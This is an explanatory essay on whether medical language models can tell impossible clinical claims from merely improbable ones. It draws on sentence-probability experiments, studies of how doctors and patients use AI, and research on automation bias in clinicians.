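# Can medical language models tell impossible claims from improbable ones?

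## What makes a medical claim impossible or only improbable

A medical claim is impossible when it cannot be true because it contradicts a definition, the patient's own record or a well-established fact of biology or physics. It is improbable when it is rarely true but could be true of the patient in question. For example, a man who reports a normal pulse in a foot that surgeons removed last year has made an impossible claim, while a man who reports that he has breast cancer has made an improbable one that may well be true. Both kinds of claim appear in the questions that clinicians and patients ask large language models. A model that helps people with their health ought to notice that the claim about the foot is impossible and take the one about cancer seriously. Models can make either error, and researchers have tested for both, but they have defined impossible and improbable differently,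 so their results are hard to interpret without some idea of what separates the two.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In training, the model predicts the next token of some existing text, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely next time. To write a reply, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The training text typically comes from internet posts, news and books, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), who studied how people and models sort possible from impossible events. Their paper, *Shades of Zero*, also explains why there is reason to expect a model trained this way to learn about the world. People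 write about events and what they observe, so the statistics of their writing carry information about what happens.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the sentence probability, which is the probability that the model gives to a whole string of words:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1) \cdot P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence differs from the probability that the sentence is true. "The patient has asthma" and "The patient has asthma, which is a disease" are true of exactly the same patients, but the longer sentence gets a lower probability because every extra word multiplies the total by a number below one. A spelling mistake also lowers the probability, while a popular falsehood may get a high one because many people have written it. Experimenters who use sentence probability to measure knowledge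 therefore compare pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, as *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) does. This removes most differences in length and phrasing, but not differences in how common the changed word is.

A model that has had only this training is a base model (Michaelov and colleagues also use the term "pretrained-only"). A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, since the internet contains many lists of questions. Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant with further training. They usually begin with example conversations in which a helpful answer follows each request. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many replies, people or other programs score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The model's probabilities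 then reflect what the scorers rewarded as well as what people tend to write. Many products also give the model a web search or a library of medical papers to draw on. An experiment on a base model's sentence probabilities therefore measures something different from an experiment on an assistant's answers, and a failure in one may not appear in the other.

### What clinicians and patients use the models for

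Clinicians have taken up these tools very quickly. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on an October 2026 study in *JAMA* of OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians look up medical information with the help of AI. Its monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and over that time practitioners submitted 270 million queries. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, made up 51.9% of the queries, and diagnosis made up 13.9%. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, stressed that doctors often use the platform in areas where they have no specific expertise, which is where they are least likely to notice that an answer rests on something impossible.

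In early 2026, more than 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used some form of AI at work. Much of this use was for paperwork, but nearly 40% of the physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

Patients also ask chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of all adults used them to find out what was causing their symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of these users found the information at least somewhat helpful. That rating measures satisfaction, and a user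 who asks about a disease that does not exist may be satisfied with a fluent account of it.

### Five classes of claim

Claims that look odd to a doctor, or ought to, fall into five classes.

| Class | Example | Could it be true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction of a definition or of the record | "An adrenal tumour is the cause of her primary hypertension"; "The pulse in his left foot is normal", where the record shows an amputation above the left knee | No |
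| Violation of biology or physics | "He was chatting with the nurse at a core temperature of 70 °C" | No |
| Invented entity | "She has bixonimania" | It is false, but the world might have contained such a disease |
| Ordinary false generalisation | "Men do not get breast cancer" | It is false, and observation shows it to be false |
| Rare but true claim | "This man has breast cancer" | Yes |

Only contradictions and violations of biology or physics are strictly impossible, and for different reasons. Primary hypertension is high blood pressure for which doctors find no other disease as the cause, so the claim that a tumour causes it is a contradiction. Anyone who knows the term can see this without meeting the patient. The claim about the foot is different, since a normal pulse in a left foot is an ordinary finding. The claim and the record cannot both be true, but the record may be wrong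 because a clerk opened the wrong chart or a surgeon wrote "left" instead of "right". The sensible response is to point out the conflict and ask about it, since a model cannot know that the chart is correct.

The claim about a patient at 70 °C is impossible because proteins in human cells lose their shape far below that temperature. People had to discover that fact about the world, and the claim contradicts no definition. Hu and colleagues use baking a cake in a freezer as an example of the same kind of impossibility. They class baking it in an air fryer as improbable and baking it inside a sigh as inconceivable, because the words "inside a sigh" describe nothing that could happen in any world. Some experiments on language models call inconceivable sentences impossible. In one example sentence from Michaelov and colleagues, a stamp discovers the cure for a disease. No patient or doctor will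 type that into a chatbot, but they might well type the claim about the adrenal tumour.

Claims about invented entities are the easiest to mistake for impossible ones. Bixonimania, for example, is a made-up eye condition that chatbots went on to describe as real. Nothing in logic or biology rules out such a condition, so the claim that a patient has bixonimania is false but not impossible. The way to discover that it is false is to search the medical literature and find no evidence of the condition.

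A philosopher might object here. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that unicorns could not have existed, because the stories never settle which animal would count as one, and the same might go for made-up diseases. But an invented disease in a test usually comes with symptoms or a cause, and some disease of that description could have existed, whatever doctors then chose to call it. (If the description contradicts itself or breaks a law of physics, the claim is impossible as well, for that separate reason.)

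A model whose training text ends in mid-2019 has no information about COVID-19, so without a search tool it can't tell a question about COVID-19 from one about an invented disease. If developers train it to reject every name it doesn't recognize, it will reject new diseases and newly approved drugs along with invented ones, but if they train it to accept unfamiliar names, it will describe the invented ones too. Developers can train it to reject contradictions in terms without this problem, because no later discovery can make them true.

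False generalisations and rare but true claims belong together because a rare but true claim is often the counterexample to a false generalisation. "Men do not get breast cancer" is false because men make up about one in a hundred cases, but it is such a good guide to most patients that it is easy to apply to the man who is the exception. "Antibiotics cure the common cold" is wrong for practically everyone, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. It still fits better with false generalisations than with violations of biology, because an exception would not force biologists to give up anything they hold firmly. An antibiotic that also acted on a cold virus would surprise them, but they could reconcile it with what they know, unlike a patient talking with a body temperature of 70 °C.

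### Where "impossible" has meant "against present knowledge"

That test depends on what biologists firmly believe, and they have been wrong before. In May 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a doctor, was skiing near Narvik in northern Norway when she fell through the ice of a stream and was trapped in the freezing water for about 80 minutes. She reached the hospital in Tromsø without a heartbeat and with a core temperature of 13.7 °C. Doctors warmed her blood with a heart-lung machine, and she survived and went back to work. A reader of her chart that evening could reasonably have called survival impossible, but no law of biology ruled it out. Cold slows the brain's use of oxygen, and heart surgeons had for decades cooled patients below 20 °C so that they could stop the circulation during an operation. The supposed limit was only the lowest temperature from which doctors had so far managed to save a patient.

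One or two pregnancies in a hundred begin outside the uterus, nearly always in a fallopian tube, and every emergency department looks out for them. They sound impossible only if pregnancy is defined as happening in the uterus. Pregnancy after a hysterectomy is a harder case, but doctors have reported several dozen, because an embryo can still implant in a tube or in the abdomen. A program that checked complaints against records would mark "hysterectomy" and "pregnant" as a contradiction, like the pulse in the missing foot. It would be wrong, and the patient might be bleeding internally.

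For most of the twentieth century, the usual view among experts was that stomach acid was too strong for bacteria to live in. This theory was wrong. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, Australia, found a bacterium in many patients' stomachs, grew it in the laboratory and argued that it caused ulcers. The bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, survives because it makes an enzyme that splits urea into ammonia and carbon dioxide. The ammonia neutralises the acid around the cell, and the bacterium shelters in the mucus that lines the stomach wall. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005. A test of impossible medical claims written in 1975 might have included "a bacterial infection of the stomach caused this ulcer", and a model that correctly accepted the claim would have lost a point.

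In medicine, "impossible" often means "against present knowledge", so confidence that a claim is impossible should depend on the reason for judging it so. The category is still useful, because some claims, such as a patient with a body temperature of 70 °C, can be rejected outright. A claim can safely be called impossible if it contradicts itself or violates physics by a wide margin. One that only exceeds the most extreme case on record is improbable, however absurd it sounds.

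### How medicine already draws the line

Drug safety has a standard way to separate the impossible from the improbable. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, many assessors judge whether the drug was the cause using the WHO-UMC scale, which comes from the World Health Organization and its drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden. Its four grades are certain, probable, possible and unlikely, and two more labels cover reports that lack the information for a judgement. *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol*, a plan for a drug trial that adopts the scale, applies "unlikely" where the time between drug and event makes a link "improbable (but not impossible)", or where disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation. A draft standard for electronic health records from HL7 (2020), an organisation that sets formats for exchanging medical data, includes the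 same parenthesis, but *Normative Application of Xiyanping Injection*, a review of bad reactions to a Chinese medicine, gives a definition with "improbable" alone.

The causality scale has no grade for "impossible", but *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* explains that an event must appear after the drug before it can be graded at all. It is strictly impossible for a rash that broke out on Monday to come from a tablet the patient first took on Tuesday, because causes do not follow their effects. If the rash appears long after a single tablet, the tablet is merely an unlikely cause. Any event that follows the drug stays on the scale, even if only at the lowest grade. This seems right, because rare reactions first come to light as a few odd reports that an impatient reader would dismiss.

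Children's growth measurements are a less clear-cut example. Analysts convert each height or weight recorded in surveys into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the median of a growth standard for healthy children. Some results are obvious recording errors, such as a length of 9.0 cm for a child of 90 cm. For the rest, analysts apply cut-offs and discard anything outside them as a "biologically implausible value". The WHO cut-offs exclude height-for-age z-scores below −6 or above +6 and weight-for-age z-scores below −6 or above +5.

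According to UNICEF's *Outliers and biologically-implausible values in population-based anthropometric surveys* (2026), these limits come from expert opinion, which adapted them from an older growth reference, and no study established where plausibility ends. Children's weights don't follow a bell curve exactly. If they did, about one child in 3.5 million would exceed +5, and an analyst could safely discard such values. US studies that tracked children over time, or verified extreme values in the field, found that a substantial share of the flagged values were probably correct, especially among the heaviest children. In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) responded by raising its own upper limits, and its limit for weight-for-age is now +8. WHO and the CDC use different growth references, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

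A second method, from a programme called SMART, relies on statistics rather than biology. It discards values more than three standard deviations from the survey's own average, on the grounds that they are very unlikely to be true in that population. If the true values followed a perfect bell curve, this would remove about 0.3% of them. Real surveys are more spread out, so they lose more. A statistician who wants a sound national average may accept the loss. But UNICEF points out that the discarded values may come disproportionately from children born early, children with disabilities and severely overweight children, and a doctor would need the discarded value to diagnose such a child. In simulations, the method also missed most measurement errors, because they fell within the permitted range. Presumably most false statements about a patient are also plausible, so a check for impossibility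 would miss them too.

### Why "hallucination" is the wrong word for this

Much of the medical literature on these failures uses the term hallucination, which usually means fluent but false output from a language model. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 publications and found no consensus on a working definition, or even on whether the word is appropriate. Some writers mean fabricated content, while others include factual errors, faulty reasoning, false citations or a mismatch with the source material. This makes it hard to compare studies, estimate how common hallucinations are, or tell whether a remedy works.

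Even a settled definition of hallucination would not separate impossible claims from improbable ones. Hallucination is a fault in what a model writes, but a claim can be impossible whoever makes it, and in many of the cases that matter the patient or the doctor made it first. A hallucination may also be possible, such as a wrong dose or a reference to an article that nobody wrote. A model that tells a man his lump cannot be breast cancer has made a dangerous mistake, but under the narrower definitions it has not hallucinated, because it did not fabricate a symptom, a disease or a source.

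Two studies that Heydari and Alavi summarise test for different kinds of error. Li and colleagues (2025) gave clinical pharmacy problems to eight AI systems, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected that a diagnosis did not fit the patient's sex. Sriram and colleagues (2025) built a urology system that looks up documents before it answers, and it identified "Aadhises" as a fabricated disease and declined to answer. The pharmacy item tests for a conflict with the patient's record. Depending on the diagnosis, that conflict may not be a true impossibility, since a transgender man can have "male" on his chart and a disease of the ovaries. The urology item tests for an invented entity. A system could pass one test and fail the other, and a single hallucination rate would not show which one it failed.

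## Why confusing the two could harm patients

Michaelov and colleagues named medicine as a critical domain for telling the impossible from the merely unlikely. They offered this as a reason for their experiments and did not test it. Their sentences mostly describe everyday events such as getting a parking ticket, and the impossible ones all have a lifeless thing doing what only a living thing can do. The case for a danger to patients therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

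1. Clinical text contains both impossible claims and improbable ones.
2. They call for different responses. A clinician should reject or query an impossible claim and investigate an improbable one.
3. A system that ranks claims only by how familiar they look will confuse them.
4. The people who use the system will not catch all its errors.

If all four are true, some of the system's mistakes will reach patients.

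The growth surveys support the premise about clinical text, since some of their extreme weights were errors and others were correct. Models also add contradictions. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 cases from 16 Kenyan clinics in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, commented on clinicians' notes. The physicians classed eight of its responses as contradicting the note. In the paper's example, the model wrote that the patient had no signs of dehydration, but the note did not mention hydration. That claim is unsupported rather than impossible, so the count of eight may be too high.

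Two invented patients show why the responses should differ. One has a record of surgery to remove her spleen and a later scan report describing a normal spleen. Somebody should find out which is wrong, because people without a spleen need extra vaccinations and fast treatment for fevers. If a model accepts the scan report and leaves the operation out of its summary, she may get neither. The other patient says he has been allergic to red meat since a tick bit him. Some tick bites do cause this allergy, though it sounds like folklore, and the reaction often comes hours after the meal, which makes it harder to recognise. He needs a blood test. If a model tells him that ticks can't cause the allergy, he may keep eating beef until he has a severe reaction.

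Familiarity is a poor guide to both patients' cases. "The spleen is normal" is a common phrase in scan reports, while an allergy to beef from a tick bite is unfamiliar. Michaelov and colleagues found that base models often preferred an impossible sentence when its words suited the topic. A familiar format may mislead chat assistants too. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes tests in which 20 models accepted errors more often in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations. In Kenya, GPT-4o flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although the reviewers considered it normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres, possibly because most of the model's training text described patients nearer sea level.

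But the premise applies only to systems that just rank claims by familiarity. An assistant can also compare a statement with the rest of the record, reason about it or look it up, and the more reliably it does so, the less the premise applies.

### Why "nearly zero" is not zero

A short calculation shows what goes wrong when a system treats a very improbable claim as impossible. Suppose that a patient might have a disease so rare that the odds are one to a million. A test then gives a result that is 10,000 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it, and so does a second, independent test. (These are very strong tests, since doctors usually count a ratio of ten as good evidence.) By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, each result multiplies the odds:

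$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = \frac{100}{1}$$

Odds of 100 to 1 are a probability of about 99%, so two findings have made a very rare disease the near-certain diagnosis. This holds only if the findings are independent. If the laboratory ran both tests on the same mislabelled tube, the second result adds almost no evidence, and the odds stay near 1 to 100.

Now suppose the starting probability is exactly zero. Zero multiplied by 10,000 is still zero, so no number of tests can raise it. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against starting at zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have left even a one-in-a-million chance that the Moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise astronauts who came back with samples of the cheese could not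 change your mind. The rule exempts statements that logic alone shows to be true or false.

Most of the claims this reference calls impossible do not qualify for that exception. "An adrenal tumour is the cause of her primary hypertension" does, because it contradicts the definition of primary hypertension. If a scan shows the tumour, the doctor should change the diagnosis, because her hypertension was never primary. The claim itself becomes no more probable. The pulse in the missing foot does not qualify, and if a second nurse also finds one, the staff should start to doubt the record. The probability of the patient chatting at 70 °C is above zero, but too small for readings from an ordinary thermometer to make the claim believable. Even a run of such readings is better evidence of a broken thermometer, because thermometers break far more often than human proteins survive that heat.

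It also matters how close to zero a claim's probability starts. If the odds of a disease started at one to a trillion, the same two test results would raise them only to 1 to 10,000, and the disease would still be very unlikely. A doctor who has dismissed both one-in-a-million and one-in-a-trillion diseases as "basically impossible" no longer has the information to tell that the tests should settle the diagnosis only for the one-in-a-million disease.

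A language model never gives a sentence a probability of exactly zero, because the formula that converts its internal scores into probabilities always produces a positive number. A claim is treated as impossible at a later step, when an assistant tells someone that something cannot happen or a program deletes every statement beyond some cut-off.

### A screening example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hospital applies such a cut-off to 10,000 notes, of which 50 contain an impossible statement and 200 contain a rare but true one. Before a model summarises each note, a program scores every statement for unlikeliness and deletes any that score above a threshold. The example makes the favourable assumption that the program never deletes an ordinary statement. If it did so in just 1% of the remaining 9,750 notes, it would make nearly 100 more mistakes.

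With a low threshold, the program deletes 45 of the impossible statements but also 160 of the rare true ones. With a high threshold, it deletes 20 of each. The last row of the table shows a program that checks for contradictions with definitions and with the rest of the record, and ignores how unusual a statement is.

| Method | False acceptances (of 50) | False rejections (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
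| Low unlikeliness threshold | 5 | 160 |
| High unlikeliness threshold | 30 | 20 |
| Check for contradictions | 10 | 10 |

The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *A* be the average harm from a false acceptance and *R* the average harm from a false rejection. The total harm is 5*A* + 160*R* with the low threshold and 30*A* + 20*R* with the high one. These are equal when *A* is 5.6 times *R*, so the hospital should choose the low threshold only if accepting an impossible statement does more than 5.6 times as much harm, on average, as deleting a rare true one. That would be hard for anyone to establish, because the harm varies so much from case to case. A note that says "left" for "right" may be harmless in one chart and lead to an operation on the wrong knee in another. A deleted statement may record a childhood illness of no consequence or be the only mention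 of a dangerous drug reaction.

The check for contradictions does better than the high threshold whatever the values of *A* and *R*, and better than the low one unless *A* is more than 30 times *R*. The numbers for the check are invented, like the others, so they are not evidence that it would work this well in practice. But the example does show that moving a single threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the program needs information besides how unlikely a claim is.

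The hospital could also keep the low threshold and have the program flag the statements for staff to check instead of deleting them. Checking all 205 would take about seven hours at two minutes each. If staff judged them correctly, the 160 rare true statements would be kept, so much of the harm came from deleting statements rather than from the score. This fix seems to me too easy to ignore, but it depends on clinicians acting on the warnings.

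Clinicians often don't fully follow a model's warnings. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 1,000 red alerts from a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups rather than single patients to a treatment. The model raised these alerts when it classified something in the notes as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel rated about 92% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the encounters and partly in 57.3%, and the panel considered their decisions unjustified in 71.6%.

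### Would good calibration be enough?

In principle, a well-calibrated model doesn't need a separate category for the impossible. It would give a one-in-a-million disease a probability of one in a million and a contradiction a far lower one, and a doctor could weigh those probabilities against the harm that a mistake would cause. Someone with accurate probabilities for everything, including the chance that the chart is wrong, could make every decision in this section without calling anything impossible.

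But calibration alone does not supply those probabilities. Of the 250 strange statements in the hospital's notes, 200 are true. A model that gives every one of them an 80% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated on this set, because 80% of them are true, but it cannot tell the rare from the impossible. For the objection to hold, the model must also be able to separate true statements from false ones, which is the ability in doubt.

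Calibration is also hardest to check at the extremes. If a model calls 3,000 claims nearly impossible and all 3,000 turn out to be false, a statistician can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in a thousand such claims are true. Verifying an estimate of one in a million the same way would take about three million claims, so without that many, the estimate is largely an extrapolation.

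A doctor also needs more than a probability to decide what to do next. The woman's normal spleen and the man's meat allergy might both get a probability of 1%, but she needs someone to check the record and he needs a blood test. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list calibration as one condition for a useful diagnostic tool, alongside the threshold for action and the consequences of each kind of error. A sensible version of the category would include the reason for doubt, such as "conflicts with the operation note", and keep the probability above zero unless the claim contradicts itself.

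### Would doctors notice?

The other objection is that a trained person reads the output and will catch the mistakes. The best evidence for this comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors saw pictures of skin conditions along with an AI system's diagnosis. Some also read an explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 model. The lay people had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. The explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the diagnosis was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady when the advice was bad, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department. Lead author Orson Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that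 a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

That may be so, but the doctors had a much harder task than the lay people. They had to name the condition from a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their score much. A better test would give wrong advice to doctors who would otherwise do well.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that comes closer. It ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. The recommendations were error-free for 22 doctors, but for the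 other 22 the researchers had deliberately inserted errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases, so the difference presumably came from the other three, where the gap in correct leading diagnoses would be about 29 points. Using the model was optional. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to use it.

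The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. I would be more cautious because the trial had no group without AI. A doctor who ignored the wrong advice would still tend to score below one who received the right answer. The gap therefore combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help, and the trial's design can't separate them.

Other studies recorded or estimated what doctors would have answered on their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions unaided and then saw an answer from Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, with links to medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

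The harm depended heavily on the model's citations. In cases where the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when none of the model's sources seemed to support it, but only 8 out of 23 times when a source did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the misleading sources may have appeared with harder questions. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who expects links to sources to protect doctors from false claims.

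Doctors also make some of the model's mistakes without its help. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. An assistant built on GPT-4o generated suggestions in every consultation but showed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, after adjustment, compared with 38.8% for those who could not. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, well over half of the cases in which doctors seemed to follow a wrong suggestion were errors they would have made anyway.

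How a system presents its advice also seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 80.0% of the time if it came as a ranked list of five diagnoses, but 30.4% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning. The model was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues found that doctors given wrong advice did worse if they saw it before making their own diagnosis.

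Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%.

In the Kenyan clinics, where the patients were real, reviewers for Agweyu and colleagues judged 115 of the 1,469 responses to contain potentially harmful advice. Clinicians appeared to follow it fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

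These studies tested wrong but mostly plausible advice from models released between 2023 and 2025, and none tested impossible claims separately. A doctor may well notice a pulse recorded in an amputated foot sooner than a plausible wrong diagnosis, at least if the same page mentions the amputation. False rejections are harder to notice. If a model leaves the tick bite out of its summary because the story sounded absurd, the doctor reading the summary sees no error, and would have to go back to the original note or ask the patient again to find the omission.

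## Experiments on the probabilities models give to sentences

Researchers can test whether a language model separates possible events from impossible ones without asking it a question. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the sentences in a minimal pair, which differ in one word so that only one describes something possible. The model gets the pair right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability. Choosing at random would be right half the time, so a score well below 50% means that something in the sentences leads the model to give the impossible ones higher probabilities.

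Researchers also use minimal pairs to test grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that a difference in probability can reveal something about grammar if both sentences carry the same message, however unlikely that message is. Pairs about possibility don't meet this condition, because changing the word also changes the message. The new word may be more common than the old one or fit the topic better, and either difference will affect the sentence's probability.

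### A cure discovered by a doctor, a guest or a stamp

Michaelov and colleagues took their English sentences from an earlier experiment on human readers. One sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". A doctor would typically discover a cure, a patient or a guest could but seldom would, and medication and stamps cannot discover anything. Among the last four words, only "patient" and "medication" have much to do with disease.

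The medication and stamp sentences, which the paper calls impossible, are better described as inconceivable, because a stamp is not the kind of thing that makes discoveries. All the sentences of this type contain what linguists call an animacy violation, in which a lifeless thing takes a role that only a living one can fill.

The researchers tested base models released by the end of 2024 on 154 English pairs for each comparison. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The paper gives the number of models as 35, but its appendix lists English scores for 40. The ranges in this table come from the appendix. Each word stands for a type of sentence, so "guest" covers every sentence with a possible but unusual word that doesn't suit the topic.

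| Should be more probable | Compared with | Accuracy, lowest to highest model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% | 100% |
| doctor | guest | 93.5–100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% | 98.1% |
| doctor | patient | 70.3–90.3% | 90.3% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% | 97.4% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% | 79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% | 79.4% |
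| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% | 31.0% |

The models did very well at rejecting inconceivable sentences when the alternative was typical. Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.1% when the test compared the doctor with the medication as the discoverer, but 79.4% when the patient replaced the doctor. Part of the higher score therefore came from the doctor being a typical discoverer and not just a possible one.

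The comparisons of the guest with the stamp and with the medication differ only in the inconceivable word. Llama 3.1 8B gave the guest the higher probability in 79.4% of pairs against the stamp, but in only 31.0% against the medication. No model reached 50% against the medication. The highest score was BLOOM 1.7B's 42.6%, which is barely consistent with chance for 154 pairs. Gemma 2 9B scored 16.8%, too low to be explained by chance.

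The 57 Mandarin pairs gave a similar result. In one of them, a student either "hung" a maths problem, which the researchers count as possible but odd, or "baffled" it, which they count as impossible. The 25 models trained on Mandarin scored between 22.4% and 50.0% on pairs of this kind. Hanging a maths problem is strange, at least in translation, and the models did little better than chance (46.6% to 69.0%) even when the impossible verb was unrelated to the topic. The Mandarin scores may therefore reflect the weakness of the possible sentences as much as the ability of the models.

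The words in these sentences varied in frequency as well as relatedness. Michaelov and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate the separate effects of three properties of each word in the English pairs: its relatedness to the rest of the sentence, its typicality according to human raters, and its frequency. A model was more likely to get a pair right if the possible word was related, typical or common, and less likely if the impossible word was. The test statistics were largest for frequency, which they treat as a confound for later work to study. Relatedness still had a clear effect after adjusting for the other two properties, but rare words probably caused some of the poor performance on individual pairs.

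### Larger models and more training

Most test scores rise as models get larger and train on more text. Michaelov and colleagues tested whether the same changes make this problem go away, using Pythia, a 2023 family of base models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. They used ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 20 saved copies of each.

The smallest fully trained model scored 54.8% on the comparison between doctor and patient, and the largest scored 77.4%. They scored 29.7% and 29.0% on the comparison between guest and medication. The largest model had scored 45.8% on that comparison before training, when its probabilities were essentially random, so training made it worse. Its score on the comparison between guest and stamp rose from 45.8% to 73.5% over the same training. The model learned something about which sentences make sense,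 but it also learned to give higher probabilities to words that suit the topic, which had the larger effect on the hardest pairs.

Pythia was trained on fewer than 300 billion tokens, which is little by later standards. But Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, scored only 31.0% on the same comparison. The paper suggests that the problem may get worse with more data. That is a reasonable reading of these results, but they cover only base models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the best public models of 2026 are far more capable.

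A model can learn this habit from its training text because texts about disease mention medication far more often than guests, so raising the probability of "medication" after "disease" improves its predictions. The cue usually helps, because a sentence's typical ending nearly always suits its topic. People also use this cue. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about a visit to an art museum and then a sentence about waiting in a long line. "Painting" and "toothbrush" make equally little sense in place of "line", and readers were equally unlikely to suggest either word, but their responses during reading showed they had anticipated "painting" more.

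One objection is that the inconceivable sentences have sensible readings. "The cure was discovered by the medication" could mean that somebody found the cure next to the medication. "By the stamp" could be the start of "by the stamp collector", although the researchers added a full stop to rule out continuations. Human raters in the original English study found the inconceivable sentences significantly less plausible than the possible ones, so alternative readings are unlikely to explain most of the result.

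### Why earlier tests gave better scores

An earlier set of experiments had been more encouraging. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five base models, dating from 2018 to 2023, on 1,215 minimal pairs. Many of the pairs contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Neither word frequency nor relatedness can favour either sentence, so a model has to use word order to work out who bought what. The five models were right on 93% to 98% of such pairs.

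The models did less well on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but one is more likely. Their accuracy on these pairs was 74% to 84%, compared with 95% for the averaged ratings of human participants. People scored 100% on the laptop pairs, partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not rate the possible sentences of this type at least one point higher, on average, than the impossible ones.

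These scores are consistent with the failures on the guest and the medication, because the possible sentence in the laptop pairs is also the typical one. The same is true of the comparisons with the doctor, where the newer models did equally well. Kauf and colleagues compared both impossible and unlikely events with typical ones, but their minimal pairs did not compare unlikely events with impossible ones, which is the comparison a doctor needs when reading about a rare disease.

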